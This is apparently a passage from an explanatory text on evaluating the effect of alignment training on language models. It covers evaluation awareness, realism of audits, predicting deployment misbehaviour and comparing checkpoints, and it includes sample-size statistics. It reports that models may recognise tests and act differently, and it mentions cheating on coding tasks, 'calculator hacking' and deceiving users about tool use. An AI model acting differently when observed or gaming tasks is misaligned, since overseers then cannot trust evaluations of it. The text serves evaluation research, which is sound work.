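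A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detection and changes in behaviour can diverge substantially. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a Petri auditor real system prompts, tools and code. A judge then mistook the audit for the real conversation in 32.8 percent of pairs, up from 4.6 percent, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating on its coding tasks didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, but the audits were still recognisable most of the time, and 50 audits per condition could easily miss a modest change.

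Awareness of tests also changes during training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using Olmo 3's internal activations. The classifiers already worked to some extent on the base model, improved after SFT and then stayed about the same. A change in awareness is therefore less likely to explain a difference in behavior between the SFT and DPO checkpoints than a difference between the base model and the finished one.

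### Evidence from deployment

Real conversations lack most of the signs of a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model counted the replies that showed any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the OpenAI team ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check the predictions. The work covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

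The method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84 percent of cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Prompts chosen for their difficulty can show what a model does in hard cases, but they are evidently a poor guide to how often it will do it.

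The method has made some large errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", a form of cheating, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real settings. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

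Deployment evidence of this kind measures how often specific faults occur, unlike the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to OpenAI's misjudgment of the GPT-4o update. But somebody has to define the faults, and the rates don't measure whether the other replies were well written. Outside researchers also usually can't see a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were weaker but still useful.

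### Comparing checkpoints before and after alignment

Having two models reply to the same conversations is also a good way to find out what an alignment stage does, provided they are checkpoints of a single model from just before and just after that stage, such as Olmo 3 after SFT and after DPO. Both get the same prompts, chat template and decoding settings, which control how the next token is picked. Preference training sharpens a model's probabilities, so results at one sampling temperature may not hold at another, and it is worth testing at least two. Each checkpoint writes perhaps 16 responses to every prompt, and the evaluator compares the two sets on several measures.

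| Measurement | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks with an answer key | Tone, length, and anything outside the answer |
| Blind comparisons of single responses | Sameness across responses, and errors that the judge overlooks |
| Rubrics | Faults that nobody listed |
| Variety among all 16 responses | Whether the responses that disappeared were any good |
| Variety among the correct responses only | Requests without an answer key, such as stories |
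| Conversations that test conduct | The quality of ordinary replies, and conduct that nobody thought to test |

Both checkpoints should face the same situations in the simulated conversations. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that an auditor improvises differently on every run, which makes two runs of the same seed hard to compare. Fixing the scenario in advance reduces this problem.

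Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used much of this design in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained copies of one SFT checkpoint of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. Llama 3.1 70B compared the responses with reference answers on several criteria. Experts checked 1,920 of its judgments and agreed with 98.4 percent of those on safety and 84.8 percent of those on whether a refusal offered a constructive alternative. The next table shows how often each model, at a low temperature, gave harmful help on two sets of dangerous requests.

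| Model | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 50.1% |

These are large improvements, but the table can't show how much of them came from learning preferences. The SFT checkpoint was trained only on general instructions, while the preference data added safety examples. The table lacks a comparison with a copy of that checkpoint given further SFT on the preferred safety responses. ORPO's training includes imitating the preferred responses, and it improved the least, which hints that imitation alone may not explain the improvements.

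The responses also changed in conciseness and variety, which the safety figures don't show. DPO and KTO generally made responses less concise than the SFT checkpoint's, while PPO made them more concise. To assess variety, Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and averaged three measures. The average hardly differed between methods, but the embedding-based measure fell for every method except ORPO, so averaging hid most of the loss.

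They also counted a tie with the reference answer as a success, as GDPval's 47.6 percent figure does. A model that wins 25 percent of its comparisons, ties 35 percent and loses 40 percent therefore has a success rate of 60 percent, although it loses more often than it wins. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately avoids this confusion.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose people prefer the aligned checkpoint in 55 percent of untied comparisons. To have an 80 percent chance of telling this from an even split, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, an evaluator needs

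$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.55-0.50}\right)^2\approx 780$$

untied comparisons. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance, which statisticians call the power of the test. A true win rate of 60 percent needs only about 190 comparisons, and one of 52 percent needs about 4,900. If 30 percent of comparisons end in a tie, the evaluator has to collect about 1,100 to get 780 untied ones.

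The formula assumes independent comparisons, but comparisons on the same prompt are correlated. With $k$ comparisons per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of independent comparisons is the total divided by $1+(k-1)\rho$. GDPval has nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If the correlation were 0.2 (an invented figure), these would be equivalent to about 760 independent comparisons. New prompts therefore improve the precision of a win rate more than extra samples on old prompts do, although measuring variety still requires several samples per prompt.

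An unreliable judge further increases the number of comparisons needed, by a large factor. Suppose people would prefer the aligned checkpoint's stories 60 percent of the time, and a model judge agrees with people on 58 percent of pairs, about the rate that Chen and colleagues found for creative writing. If the judge's errors don't favour either checkpoint, it will prefer the aligned one in $0.58\times0.60+0.42\times0.40$, or 51.6 percent, of comparisons. Detecting that preference takes about 7,700 comparisons instead of 190. If the errors do favour one checkpoint, more comparisons won't correct the bias and will make a wrong answer look more certain.

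Testing many properties also makes false positives more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of showing at least one difference where none exists. Using a 0.5 percent level for each test brings that chance back to about 5 percent, but raises the number of comparisons needed to detect a 55 percent win rate from 780 to about 1,330.
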